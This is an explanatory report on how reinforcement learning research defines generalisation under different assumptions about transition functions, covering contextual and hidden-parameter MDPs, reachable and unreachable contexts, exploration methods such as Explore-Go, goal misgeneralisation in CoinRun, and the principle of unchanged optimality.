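# Assumptions about transition functions in definitions of generalisation in reinforcement learning

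## Background: environments, transition functions and contexts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The transition function, or dynamics, is the rule that determines how the environment responds to actions. In a video game, this rule covers how far a character jumps and what happens when it touches lava. For a robot, the rule is mostly the laws of physics.

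For a long time, researchers mostly trained and tested each agent in the same environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) includes the popular Atari and MuJoCo benchmarks in this category and reports that the resulting agents do badly after even slight changes to the environment. Research on generalisation therefore tests agents on variants they did not train on. A variant is one particular version of an environment, such as one game level or one robot with a given mass. Whether an agent passes depends heavily on how the new variants may differ from the old ones. Researchers make quite different assumptions about this, most of all about the transition function.

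### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) traces to work by Richard Bellman in 1957. An MDP has five parts. S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function T(s′|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s,a,s′) assigns a number to each such step. The initial state distribution p(s₀) gives the probability that an episode, one run from start to finish, begins in state s₀.

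The transition function T is Markov if the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A modeller can usually meet this condition by including enough information in the state. For example, the state of a moving ball should include its velocity as well as its position, because its next position depends on both.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, either over a fixed number of steps or with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

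return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Since starting states, transitions and the policy itself may all involve chance, one compares policies by their average return, here written J(π). An optimal policy is one whose J(π) no other policy exceeds. To see where the transition function enters, consider how likely one particular course of events is:

p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

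The agent controls only the π factors. If T changes after training, the policy still defines how to choose actions, but the same actions now lead to different states with different probabilities, so J(π) can rise or fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

### What the agent can see and remember

Unlike in the setting described so far, the agent often cannot observe the state directly. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations O and an emission function φ, which determines what the agent sees in each state. Different states may produce the same observation.

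A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. A policy with memory can use the whole history of observations and actions (and rewards, in Kirk and colleagues' version), for example through a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step. When the agent sees the full state, memory brings no advantage, because some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal, a classical result restated in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015). This result does not hold under partial observability. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives a small example with two states that the agent cannot tell apart but that require different actions. Any fixed response to the shared observation is wrong in one of the states, so the agent needs either memory or some randomness.

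Histories grow with every step, but a compact summary exists. Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, recall that the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything seen and done so far, contains all the information in the history that matters for deciding. After action a and observation o the agent updates its belief b by

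b′(s′) ∝ p(o|s′) · Σₛ T(s′|s,a) · b(s)

where p(o|s′) is the probability of seeing o in state s′ and the symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to one. The formula contains T. An agent that reasons in this way about what it cannot see has to know, or have learned, how the environment responds to actions.

The benefit of memory varies widely between problems. One can construct problems in which the best memoryless policy is arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. But when Cohen and Parmentier ran their method on a large public library of POMDPs, they were surprised to find that the best memoryless policy came within 20 per cent of the optimum in 60 per cent of cases. The library is a mixed collection of planning problems, so this figure doesn't indicate how well memoryless policies do when what is hidden is which variant of the environment the agent is in.

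### Contexts

An MDP describes one environment. To speak of training on some variants and testing on others one needs a model of the whole family, and most of the literature uses the contextual MDP. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced it with commercial websites in mind. How a visitor reacts to a page depends on age, gender or location, which the website may not know and which do not change during the visit. Hallak and colleagues call such background variables the context c, and let each context pick out an MDP of its own:

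M(c) = (S, A, T_c, R_c, p_c)

All members of the family share the same states and actions, but their transitions, rewards and starting states may depend on the context c. Hallak and colleagues analysed the case where only the transitions vary and the learner cannot observe c.

Kirk and colleagues write the same idea differently, following Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They make the context a component of the state. A full state is then a pair (s,c), there is one transition function over such pairs, and it must satisfy

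T((s′,c′)|(s,c),a) = 0 whenever c′ ≠ c

At the start of each episode, the context is drawn from a distribution p(c), and it stays fixed until the episode ends. In Procgen, a suite of video games that OpenAI built for testing generalisation, the context is the random seed used to generate a level. In medicine, one of Kirk and colleagues' examples, it would be the patient, since patients respond differently to the same treatment. The context can affect everything except the set of actions, though in a benchmark that varies only colours and camera angles, it affects only observations.

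The definition does not specify whether the agent can observe the context. If the context matters and the agent cannot determine it from the current observation, the context is hidden and the problem is a POMDP, even if the agent observes everything else. One could in principle treat every random outcome inside a simulator as part of the context, which would make every environment deterministic given its context. Kirk and colleagues do not do this, on the grounds that nobody controls such randomness in the real world. The context therefore determines which transition function applies, but that function can still be stochastic.

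Assuming that the context stays constant during an episode is convenient, because whatever an agent learns about it early on remains true until the end. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) objects that this is rarely the case in the real world. A robot that leaves a paved path to let a pedestrian pass is suddenly on grass, with different friction, and its battery drains as a result of its own actions. This is a stronger criticism of what researchers choose to study than of the formalism, since a quantity that changes during an episode can go into the ordinary part of the state, which is how *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) handles a changing coefficient of friction. The convention is still in use, and *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes context as the long-term properties of an environment that stay fixed during an episode.

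### Training variants, test variants and the gap between them

An experiment on generalisation selects two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. Write J(π,c) for the average return of policy π in the variant with context c. The average over a set C of contexts, weighted by how often each one occurs, is

J(π,C) = Σ p(c) · J(π,c) / Σ p(c), with both sums running over the contexts c in C.

During training, the agent interacts only with variants from C_train, and the aim is to maximise J(π,C_test). Kirk and colleagues call this zero-shot policy transfer, which this report shortens to "zero-shot transfer". In the usual Procgen experiment, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and researchers then measure its return on levels drawn from the game's full range.

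"Zero-shot" rules out further training on the test variants but allows adaptation within a test episode. Kirk and colleagues allow the policy to have memory, so an agent may spend its first steps finding out which variant it is in and act accordingly for the rest of the episode, as long as it carries nothing over to the next one. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) instead uses "zero-shot RL" to mean handling new reward functions. Some works, including *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), also require that C_train and C_test share no contexts, whereas Kirk and colleagues' definition permits overlap. In Procgen, for example, the full range of levels includes the 200 used in training.

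The generalisation gap compares performance on the two sets:

GenGap(π) = J(π,C_train) − J(π,C_test)

An agent that averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on the test levels has a gap of 3. Researchers usually report the test return as well as the gap, because an agent that acts at random on every level typically has a gap of about zero.

### What "new variants" leaves open

These formulas don't specify which contexts belong in C_test, or what a context may alter. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) describes generalisation broadly as performing well in "semantically similar environments", but acknowledges that it remains unclear what it means for environments to be similar. Two early experimental papers made very different choices. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied only changes that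 affect the dynamics, and kept goals and rewards fixed. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, gave all their environments the same transition function and rewards, so that only the initial state differed. An agent could therefore generalise well by one paper's standard and badly by the other's.

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that testing an agent only on new starting states can overstate how well it generalises. The paper trains a standard agent on the default version of a simulated pendulum, then rescales the pendulum's properties, one at a time, to between 0.1 and 2.2 times their usual values. Changing the range of starting angles or starting speeds made hardly any difference. Changing gravity or the pendulum's length, both of which alter the transition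 function, led to poor performance at several settings. The agent had trained on only one variant, and the result for starting angles and speeds is perhaps unsurprising because a pendulum swings through many angles wherever it starts.

Available test environments also differ in what they vary. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues catalogue, 42 vary the starting states and 19 vary the transition function, but just one varies the transition function alone. In the benchmark library that Benjamins and colleagues built, however, 99 per cent of the 145 adjustable properties influence the dynamics.

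Observations, starting states, rewards and transition functions can all vary, and each kind of change affects the agent differently. New colours on the walls of a maze may confuse a neural network, but the correct route stays the same. A new starting position doesn't change the effect of any action. A new reward function can turn a good action into a bad one, and Kirk and colleagues note that the agent often needs some indication of its goal if a single policy is to cope with all the variants. A new transition function can also turn a good action into a bad one, in a state that looks exactly as it did in training. This report focuses on transition functions because researchers disagree about whether the agent should receive any indication of such a change. Some require the transition function to be the same everywhere. Others let it differ in a way the agent can see, in a way it cannot see,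 or only by a small amount. Still others judge an agent by the worst transition function in some set. The meaning of "performs well on new variants" depends on which of these assumptions is made.

### A river crossing

For example, an agent might have to cross a river once. It can take a bridge, whose surface is either dry or icy, or a detour. It can also test the surface before deciding.

| Action | Result when dry | Result when icy | Reward |
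|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | across with probability 0.9, otherwise a fall | across with probability 0.2, otherwise a fall | 1 for getting across, 0 for a fall |
| Detour | across for certain | across for certain | 0.6 |
| Test | back at the start, surface revealed | back at the start, surface revealed | −0.05 |

The episode ends when the agent gets across or falls, and the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards. The context is the condition of the bridge, which stays the same throughout an episode. Both variants have the same rewards, actions and starting state. Their transition functions differ only in the probability that the bridge holds, T(across|start, bridge), which is 0.9 in one variant and 0.2 in the other.

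The set-up can vary in whether the agent can see from the starting state if the bridge is icy, and in whether the training and test sets contain dry bridges, icy bridges or any mix of the two. The test step is fixed. It shows the agent the surface once, then returns the agent to the same starting state with the same view as before, so the agent can use the result only if it remembers what it saw.

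## One transition function shared by all variants

The oldest sense of generalisation in reinforcement learning involves only one environment, and therefore one transition function. Most environments have far more states than an agent can visit during training, so even an agent that never leaves its training environment will come across states it has not seen and has to act well in them.

### Unseen states in one environment

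Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a measure for this setting called "base generalization". Take two policies, π₁ and π₂, each the output of a training algorithm that took the same number of steps in the same environment. Their base generalization is the difference between their average returns in that environment:

J(π₁) − J(π₂)

Base generalization resembles the generalisation gap, but it compares two policies in one environment, whereas the gap compares one policy on two sets of variants. The idea is that neither algorithm could visit every state in the steps available, so the one with the higher return made better use of the states it visited. But it may instead have visited more useful states, and Korkmaz acknowledges that exploration plays a dominant role. In a deterministic game that always starts the same way, an algorithm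 can also score well by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it. Base generalization is therefore closer to a measure of how efficiently an algorithm learns than of how well it copes with unfamiliar situations.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, focus instead on which states the agent faces. They divide an environment's states into three sets. On-policy states are those the trained agent encounters when it follows its own policy from the usual start. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would encounter but this one doesn't. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy can reach from the usual start. Witty and colleagues ignore states that come up with less than some very small probability. They call good performance on these three sets repetition, interpolation and extrapolation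 respectively.

Good performance has two parts. For an on-policy state s, the requirement is

|v̂(s) − v(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v(s) < β

where v̂(s) is the return the agent expects from s onwards, v(s) is the return it actually gets on average, v*(s) is the best possible, and δ and β are small numbers. The agent must be nearly right about how well it will do, and it must do nearly as well as possible. The conditions for the other two sets are the same, except that they apply to every action in a state.

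Witty and colleagues regard only extrapolation as real generalisation, because an agent can pass the tests for repetition and interpolation just by looking up values in a table. If the table has a separate entry for each state and action, enough exploration will make every entry for a reachable state correct. Off-policy states also pose a practical difficulty, because an evaluator who did not watch the training cannot tell whether the agent visited them.

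Extrapolation requires the transition function to be defined for states that the agent does not encounter in training. Witty and colleagues count only states for which the transition function specifies what happens next. This excludes a random pattern of pixels in a video game, from which nobody would expect an agent to play well. They class changes to the transition function itself as transfer learning, a separate problem. An agent that starts in an unfamiliar state may soon reach familiar ones, where what it learned still works. If the transition function has changed, what it learned may not work even in familiar states.

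They tested this on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player scores by walking along line segments while avoiding five enemies. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each action, trained on a copy of the game whose state the researchers could edit. Filling in one segment before the game began cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though this put it, if anything, closer to completing the level. When the researchers filled in up to four segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often finished without crossing a single segment.

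The edited games were not simply harder, since agents trained on them from the beginning earned 77 per cent of the original agent's reward with segments filled in and 90 per cent with random starting positions. With enemies removed, they earned only 14 per cent, so a low score in that condition is difficult to interpret. Amidar is also an extreme case, because in the researchers' copy the start was always the same and the enemies moved on a fixed timetable. An agent could therefore do well in training without having to react to anything new.

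Adding 50 random actions to the start of every training episode almost doubled the agent's reward in all the unreachable conditions, even though random actions can only lead to reachable states. But the same agents were not consistently better when the researchers gave the enemies a new movement rule, which changes the transition function, and retrained part of the network. So, at least in this game, performance in new states under the old dynamics was a poor predictor of learning under new dynamics.

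Whether a change counts as a new state or a new transition function depends on what the modeller includes in the state. One of the edits added a line segment to the board, letting the player walk where it previously couldn't. Witty and colleagues count this as a new state because they treat the board's layout as part of the state. A modeller who left it out would have to say that the transition function had changed.

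### Reachable and unreachable contexts

The same distinction applies to a family of variants that differ only in their starting states. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) calls a state reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it in the training variants. A context is reachable if its episodes start in a reachable state, and unreachable otherwise. In a maze with fixed walls and a fixed goal, a new starting square is usually reachable, because the agent could have walked there during training. A maze with a new background colour is unreachable, because the agent's actions cannot change the colour.

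Once an agent is in a reachable state, it can only move to other reachable states. If a sequence of actions leads from a training start to s, and an action in s can lead to s′, then the sequence followed by that action can lead to s′. An episode in a reachable test context therefore never leaves the set of reachable states, and a policy that is optimal throughout this set is optimal in every reachable test context. This argument depends on the transition function being the same in training and testing, and on the agent being able to see everything that matters for its choice of action.

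So an agent can succeed on reachable contexts just by covering more of the training variants. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) concedes that "generalisation" may not be the best word for this, since a policy that completely overfits to the reachable states would do perfectly. On unreachable contexts, an agent that has learned the right action for every reachable state may still do arbitrarily badly, because its behaviour depends on how its neural network extends what it learned to inputs of a kind it never received.

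In the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks, each episode starts with the body in a random configuration. According to *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, only six of its environments, including Reacher and Swimmer, would have unreachable test contexts, because the agent cannot move the target during an episode. In the others, the agent could get from any starting configuration to any other, so a good score on new configurations may only show that the agent explored well.

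In their 2023 paper, Weltevrede and his co-authors tested both kinds of context in Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms with one-square doorways between them. A variant is defined by the positions of the doorways, the position of the goal, and the agent's starting square and direction. The agent can change only its own square and direction, so two variants are reachable from each other exactly when they have the same doorways and goal. (The doorways determine where the agent can walk, but the agent sees them, and the researchers count them as part of the state, so one transition function covers all the variants.)

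They trained a DQN on 40 starting states and built two test sets of 40 each. The reachable set kept each training variant's doorways and goal but moved the agent. The unreachable set was a copy of the reachable one with new doorways. They then varied how quickly the agent's rate of random actions fell, over periods ranging from 50,000 steps to all 500,000 steps of training. They stored every step so that the network could keep learning from it.

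More exploration barely affected the return on the training variants. It increased the share of reachable states in which the agent chose the best action and raised the return on the reachable test set, as expected from the argument. It also raised the return on the unreachable test set, which does not follow from the argument. The agent with more random starts in Amidar had shown the same pattern.

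An agent that fails on the test set of reachable contexts never learned to handle parts of its own training variants. More exploration of those variants could in principle fix this, without adding new ones. If the agent fails on the test set of unreachable contexts, it may have nothing left to learn from its training variants, and may need different variants or a network that generalises differently.

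### How exploration can help with unreachable contexts

In their later work, Weltevrede and his co-authors start their explanation with a small example. The environment is a cross on a 5-by-5 grid, and the agent has to move from the end of one arm to the centre. The four training variants each have a different starting arm and background colour. Moving sideways at the end of an arm takes the agent to the end of the next arm. In the test variants, the agent starts from the same four places but the background is white.

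An agent that starts at the top and takes the shortest route only moves down and sees only one background colour. The same holds for the other three arms. Along the best routes, the colour therefore predicts the best action perfectly, and the network can learn to respond to the colour instead of its position. A network that has learned this cannot use a white background to choose an action. If the agent also visits the other arms in each variant, it sees every colour together with every best action, so the colour no longer predicts which action is best.

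Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, learns mostly from what the current policy does, so a PPO agent that has found the best routes sees little else. Over 100 repetitions of training on this example, the standard PPO agent mastered the training variants but did not reliably reach the centre on a white background. A PPO agent that took up to eight random steps at the start of each training episode learned more slowly but did significantly better on the white background.

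The additional states work much like data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples, such as recoloured images, so that a network learns to ignore the alteration. Here the altered copies come from the training variants themselves, so they only help with differences that already occur among those variants. The agent can learn by exploring that the cross's colour doesn't matter because the cross has four colours in training, but no amount of exploration would teach it this if all four variants were blue.

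Exploration also has a cost. When a DQN takes action a in a state and arrives in s′ with reward r, it adjusts its estimate for that action towards

r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)

where Q(s′,a′) is its own current estimate of the return after action a′ in s′, and the maximum is over all actions a′. If the agent passed through s′ while exploring and never tried the action it believes to be best there, the network is learning from a guess. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* calls the average difference between the estimated and the true best values the value error. In theory, wrong values introduce new accidental patterns for the network to learn.

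Four Rooms is small enough to calculate the true values, so the researchers could measure this. They trained a DQN on 200 variants and tested it on 200 unreachable ones, repeating the experiment 20 times. When they added some random steps to the training data, the training return barely changed and the test return rose slightly, but the value error increased.

Their method, Explore-Go, is meant to provide the wider coverage without the error. Each training episode begins with a random number of exploration steps, up to 50 in this experiment, during which the agent ignores the reward. The agent then treats the state it has reached as the start of the episode and learns only from what happens next. Because it seeks the reward from there using its own policy, it learns what its preferred actions actually lead to. Test episodes have no exploration phase.

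Explore-Go improved the return on unreachable variants with both DQN and PPO. The comparison counted its exploration steps as part of the training budget, so the agent did better while learning from less data. A method that explores heavily throughout training tried more of the possible state-action pairs than Explore-Go, but had a larger value error and did worse in the tests. Adding Explore-Go's exploration steps to the training data raised its value error and lowered its test return.

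These comparisons fit the explanation but do not prove it, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not fully isolated the trade-off between coverage and value error. Each method changes several things at once, including which states the agent trains on most. Results on two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite were also weaker. When the agent received a short list of numbers describing the robot's state, the advantage was slight and possibly due to chance. With camera images, it was clear on one of the tasks. One would expect this difference if the benefit came mainly from learning to ignore visual details, but the two experiments also used different training algorithms and numbers of training variants.

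### The same dynamics with a different appearance

The white background in the cross example changes only the agent's observations. More generally, variants may share their transition function, rewards and starting states and differ only in the emission function φ.

A common model for this is the block MDP, in which each observation can come from only one underlying state, so some function f recovers the state from the observation, s = f(o). If the same f works for all the variants, a policy that uses the observation only to compute f(o) will choose actions with the same probabilities in a given state, whatever the variant. The starting states and transitions are also the same, so each sequence of states and actions has the same probability in every variant, and the policy's average return is the same too. One memoryless policy can therefore be optimal in all the variants.

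The same f must work across all the variants together. If lava is red and the floor grey in one variant, and the other way round in another, the same picture can come from two different states. No suitable f then exists, and the agent needs memory or some other clue to tell the states apart. A researcher who tests an agent on arbitrary recolourings might therefore be setting an impossible task.

Where a suitable f exists, a drop in return means that the agent has not learned to use the observation in this way. Researchers call this observational overfitting when the agent has linked its actions to a feature that happened to accompany the right action in training, as the background colour did in the cross. The agent may still have learned what its actions do. One can check this by testing it from the same starting states in the original colours. If it succeeds there and fails after the repainting,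 the dynamics cannot be the cause, because they are the same in both tests.

### The same dynamics with a different goal

Variants can also share a transition function and have different reward functions. The average return of a policy π under a reward function R is

J(π) = Σ d(s,a,s′) · R(s,a,s′)

where d(s,a,s′) is how many times, on average, an episode under π contains the step from s to s′ by action a, with later steps discounted if the return is. The sum runs over all possible steps. These numbers depend on the starting states, the transition function and the policy, and the reward function plays no part in them. An agent that has learned them for a large collection of policies can therefore work out how each policy would do under a completely new reward function, without taking a single action. This possibility is the attraction of "zero-shot RL" in the sense of handling new reward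 functions.

In the river crossing, suppose that the bridge is always dry and the agent has learned to take it, for an average return of 0.9. The reward for the detour then rises from 0.6 to 0.95. The bridge is as safe as before, but the detour is now the better choice. An agent that learned only to take the bridge will keep taking it, whereas one that learned that the bridge holds with probability 0.9 can compare 0.9 with 0.95 and switch, if it is given the new reward.

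An agent has no way to know its new goal unless something in its input identifies it. When an agent fails a test with a new goal, one should therefore first check whether the input did so. If it did not, the failure is weak evidence of what the agent had learned. If the goal was clear, the agent either did not turn what it knew about the dynamics into a plan for the new goal, or never learned the dynamics in the part of the environment that the old goal gave it no reason to visit.

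Many tests that seem to change the goal keep the same reward rule and move an object instead. The Explore-Go experiments include a task from ViZDoom, a set of environments based on the shooter game Doom, in which the agent must find a green vest in a labyrinth. The agent's view is limited, so the researchers gave it a network with memory. The vest could be in any of four places during training and any of 14 in the tests. This could be described as 14 reward functions or as one rule, "reach the vest", with 14 vest positions. Either way, the test contexts with a new vest position are unreachable, since the agent cannot move the vest. Explore-Go again did better than the standard agent.

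### CoinRun: competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) kept the rule the same but moved an object, and the agent failed in a way that the return alone doesn't explain. They used CoinRun, a Procgen platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In the training levels, it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach.

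The agent learned to reach the coin reliably in training. In the tests, it still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its capabilities in the new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. In their view, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the dynamics, and goals to understanding the reward function.

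Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One is that the policy pursues some reward function, and the other is that it is just some policy with no particular aim. The probability of τ under the first explanation, averaged over all possible reward functions, is p_agt(τ). Its probability under the second, averaged over all possible policies, is p_dev(τ). A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its test return is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. Langosco and colleagues could calculate these probabilities only in a small grid world. They based their claim about CoinRun on the agent's observed behaviour.

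The training and test levels have the same transition function and reward rule, and the agent can see the coin. The test levels are unreachable contexts, because no action moves the coin away from the wall. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same return in every training level, so the agent cannot learn from training which goal is intended. Exploration does not help here as it did in the coloured cross, because the coin stays at the end of a training level however widely the agent explores it.

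Changing the training levels helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of them, the agent went for the coin far more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the original result and finds that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level is enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the goal was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

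The coin score by itself is a poor measure of whether an agent is trying to get the coin, since an agent that runs through a level will often bump into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment with 100,000 training levels, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference could mean only that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin for a similar baseline, and their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often. That agent may have had a weak tendency to go for the coin, or it may just have moved better.

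The dynamics did not change and the agent reached the end of the new levels, so neither a change in dynamics nor an inability to move through the levels can explain the failure. A researcher who sees only that the return has dropped, and concludes that the agent can't cope with new levels, would be wrong about the cause. Still, "knowledge of the dynamics" may be too generous a description of a network that only maps images to actions. The agent may contain nothing like a model of how the game works, and it had never seen what happens when it touches a coin halfway through a level.

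An agent can choose quite consistently between two goals that differ only in appearance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour instead of shape. Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Twelve agents had one goal, and the other 96 had a second training stage that could introduce a new goal. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that none of the agents had trained on.

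Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the difference between two scores determines how likely the agent is to prefer one object to the other. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore largely consistent, even though their training had set no right answer in these situations. Shape generally had more influence than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow in a new task. Preferences from the first training stage also persisted through the second. Two agents with the same dynamics, latest goal and reward for reaching it can therefore behave differently in the same test because of what they learned earlier.

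The training objective may matter as well. If the coin is away from the wall in only 2 per cent of levels, an agent that always ignores it loses on average at most 0.2 of the 10 points available. An algorithm that only approximately maximises the average return could easily miss this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead examines minimising the agent's largest regret in any variant, where regret is the best achievable return minus the return the agent obtained. The agent's regret in the rare levels can reach 10 points, however rare they are. The paper proves that approximately maximising the average return can lead to goal misgeneralisation and that approximately minimising the largest expected regret cannot. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn variants, but they did not always find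 the policy described by the theory. Average return can sometimes be a strong enough signal, since in CoinRun 2 per cent of levels was enough to make a large difference.

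## Transition functions that differ between variants

In Amidar, CoinRun and the coloured cross, a given action in a given state had the same effect in every level. Many researchers want agents to cope when that effect changes. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a legged robot that learns to walk on a tiled floor and then has to walk on asphalt, or with cargo on its back. The robot may recognise its situation correctly and still slip, because its leg movements no longer have the effect they had in training.

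The assumption is now that each context c has its own transition function T_c. For at least two contexts c₁ and c₂, and some state, action and next state,

T_c₁(s′|s,a) ≠ T_c₂(s′|s,a)

Researchers who study variants with different transition functions usually give them all the same reward function, so that any change in the return comes from the dynamics. How well an agent can be expected to perform then depends on whether it can identify the current variant's transition function, T_c.

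### Visible and hidden contexts

A context is visible if the agent can read from its current observation at least the part of the context that matters for choosing an action. Otherwise it is hidden. When the context is visible, a policy can take the form π(a|s,c) and respond differently to the same state in different variants.

The same context can be visible to the agent in one experiment and hidden in another. CARL, a benchmark library by Benjamins and colleagues, lets researchers include quantities such as gravity and friction in the agent's input or leave them out, without changing the simulated physics. To understand what a test requires of the agent, readers therefore need to know both which quantities varied and which ones the agent received as input.

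Benjamins and colleagues show why this matters with a three-state environment. In one variant, action a₀ leads from the start to a state worth 10 points. In another, a₀ leads to a state worth 1 point, and a different action leads to the 10-point state. A policy that depends only on the state must act the same way in both variants, so it is suboptimal in at least one. More generally, for any two variants, either some policy that ignores the context is optimal in both, or there is a conflict state, which the agent can reach in both variants and in which the best action differs. An optimal policy for a whole family of variants is therefore guaranteed to exist only if the policy can depend on the context.

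Such a policy exists because it can look up the context and follow the best policy for that context. This does not tell the agent how to act in a context it has never met. If Procgen printed the random seed on the screen, the context would be visible in the strict sense, but the agent would learn nothing from the seed about a new level, since level 10 resembles level 9 no more than any other. By contrast, a pendulum behaves similarly when gravity is 9 and when it is 10 metres per second squared. A visible context makes success possible, but the agent can learn from old contexts how to act in new ones only if similar context values also have similar dynamics.

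### Hidden-parameter MDPs

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, proposed what has become a common model of the hidden case. Someone who swings several bats will find that they differ in weight and length, but no bat changes in the middle of a swing. In a hidden-parameter MDP, or HiP-MDP, the transition function is

T(s′|s,a,θ)

where θ is a short list of numbers that the agent cannot observe. Each new task comes with a value of θ from some probability distribution, and this value stays fixed until the next task. The agent knows when a new task begins, and the reward function never changes. So θ is a hidden context that affects only the transitions.

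A HiP-MDP is a POMDP, but an unusually convenient one. Once the agent knows θ, it faces an ordinary MDP, and θ does not move while the agent is trying to find it out. The belief update from the background section therefore loses its sum over hidden states. After a step from s to s′ by action a, the agent only has to compute

b′(θ) ∝ T(s′|s,a,θ) · b(θ)

Suppose the agent at the river thinks the bridge is equally likely to be dry or icy, then watches another traveller get across. A dry bridge holds with probability 0.9 and an icy one with probability 0.2, so the agent's probability that the bridge is dry rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82.

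This calculation requires the agent to know how θ affects the dynamics. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's agent learns this from earlier tasks. In their model, the change in each state variable is a weighted sum of functions of the state. All tasks share the functions but each has its own weights, so in a new task the agent only has to estimate a few weights.

They tried the model on CartPole, in which a cart must move left or right to keep a pole upright. They learned the shared functions from seven settings of the pole's mass and length, then estimated the weights for a range of settings from 50 data points each. A model that pooled the earlier data as if from one task made squared errors about three times as large in predicting changes in the cart's velocity, and six times as large for the pole's angular velocity. The errors for changes in position and angle were almost the same, as expected,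 because over one time step those changes depend only on the current velocities.

### The principle of unchanged optimality

For an agent without memory, a hidden parameter may put the best return in each variant out of reach. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that this is a fault in the benchmark. Their argument runs as follows:

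1. A benchmark for generalisation should allow at least one policy to be optimal in every training and test variant. This is the principle of unchanged optimality.
2. In simulated robot tasks, a change in gravity or friction changes which movements are possible, and so changes the best action.
3. The robot's observation often contains only the positions and velocities of its joints at one moment. Gravity affects acceleration, which one cannot work out from a single velocity. A memoryless policy therefore receives the same input under weak and strong gravity, and has to respond in the same way.
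4. So no memoryless policy is optimal in all the variants, and a benchmark that hides gravity from memoryless agents asks for something that none of them can do.

Irpan and Song defend the principle by comparison with image classification. Changing the brightness of a picture of a dog does not change its correct label, and no picture is correctly labelled both "dog" and "cat". A classifier can therefore label every picture correctly, and that classifier also has the lowest average error. But when gravity changes and the agent cannot observe the change, the same input has different correct answers in different variants.

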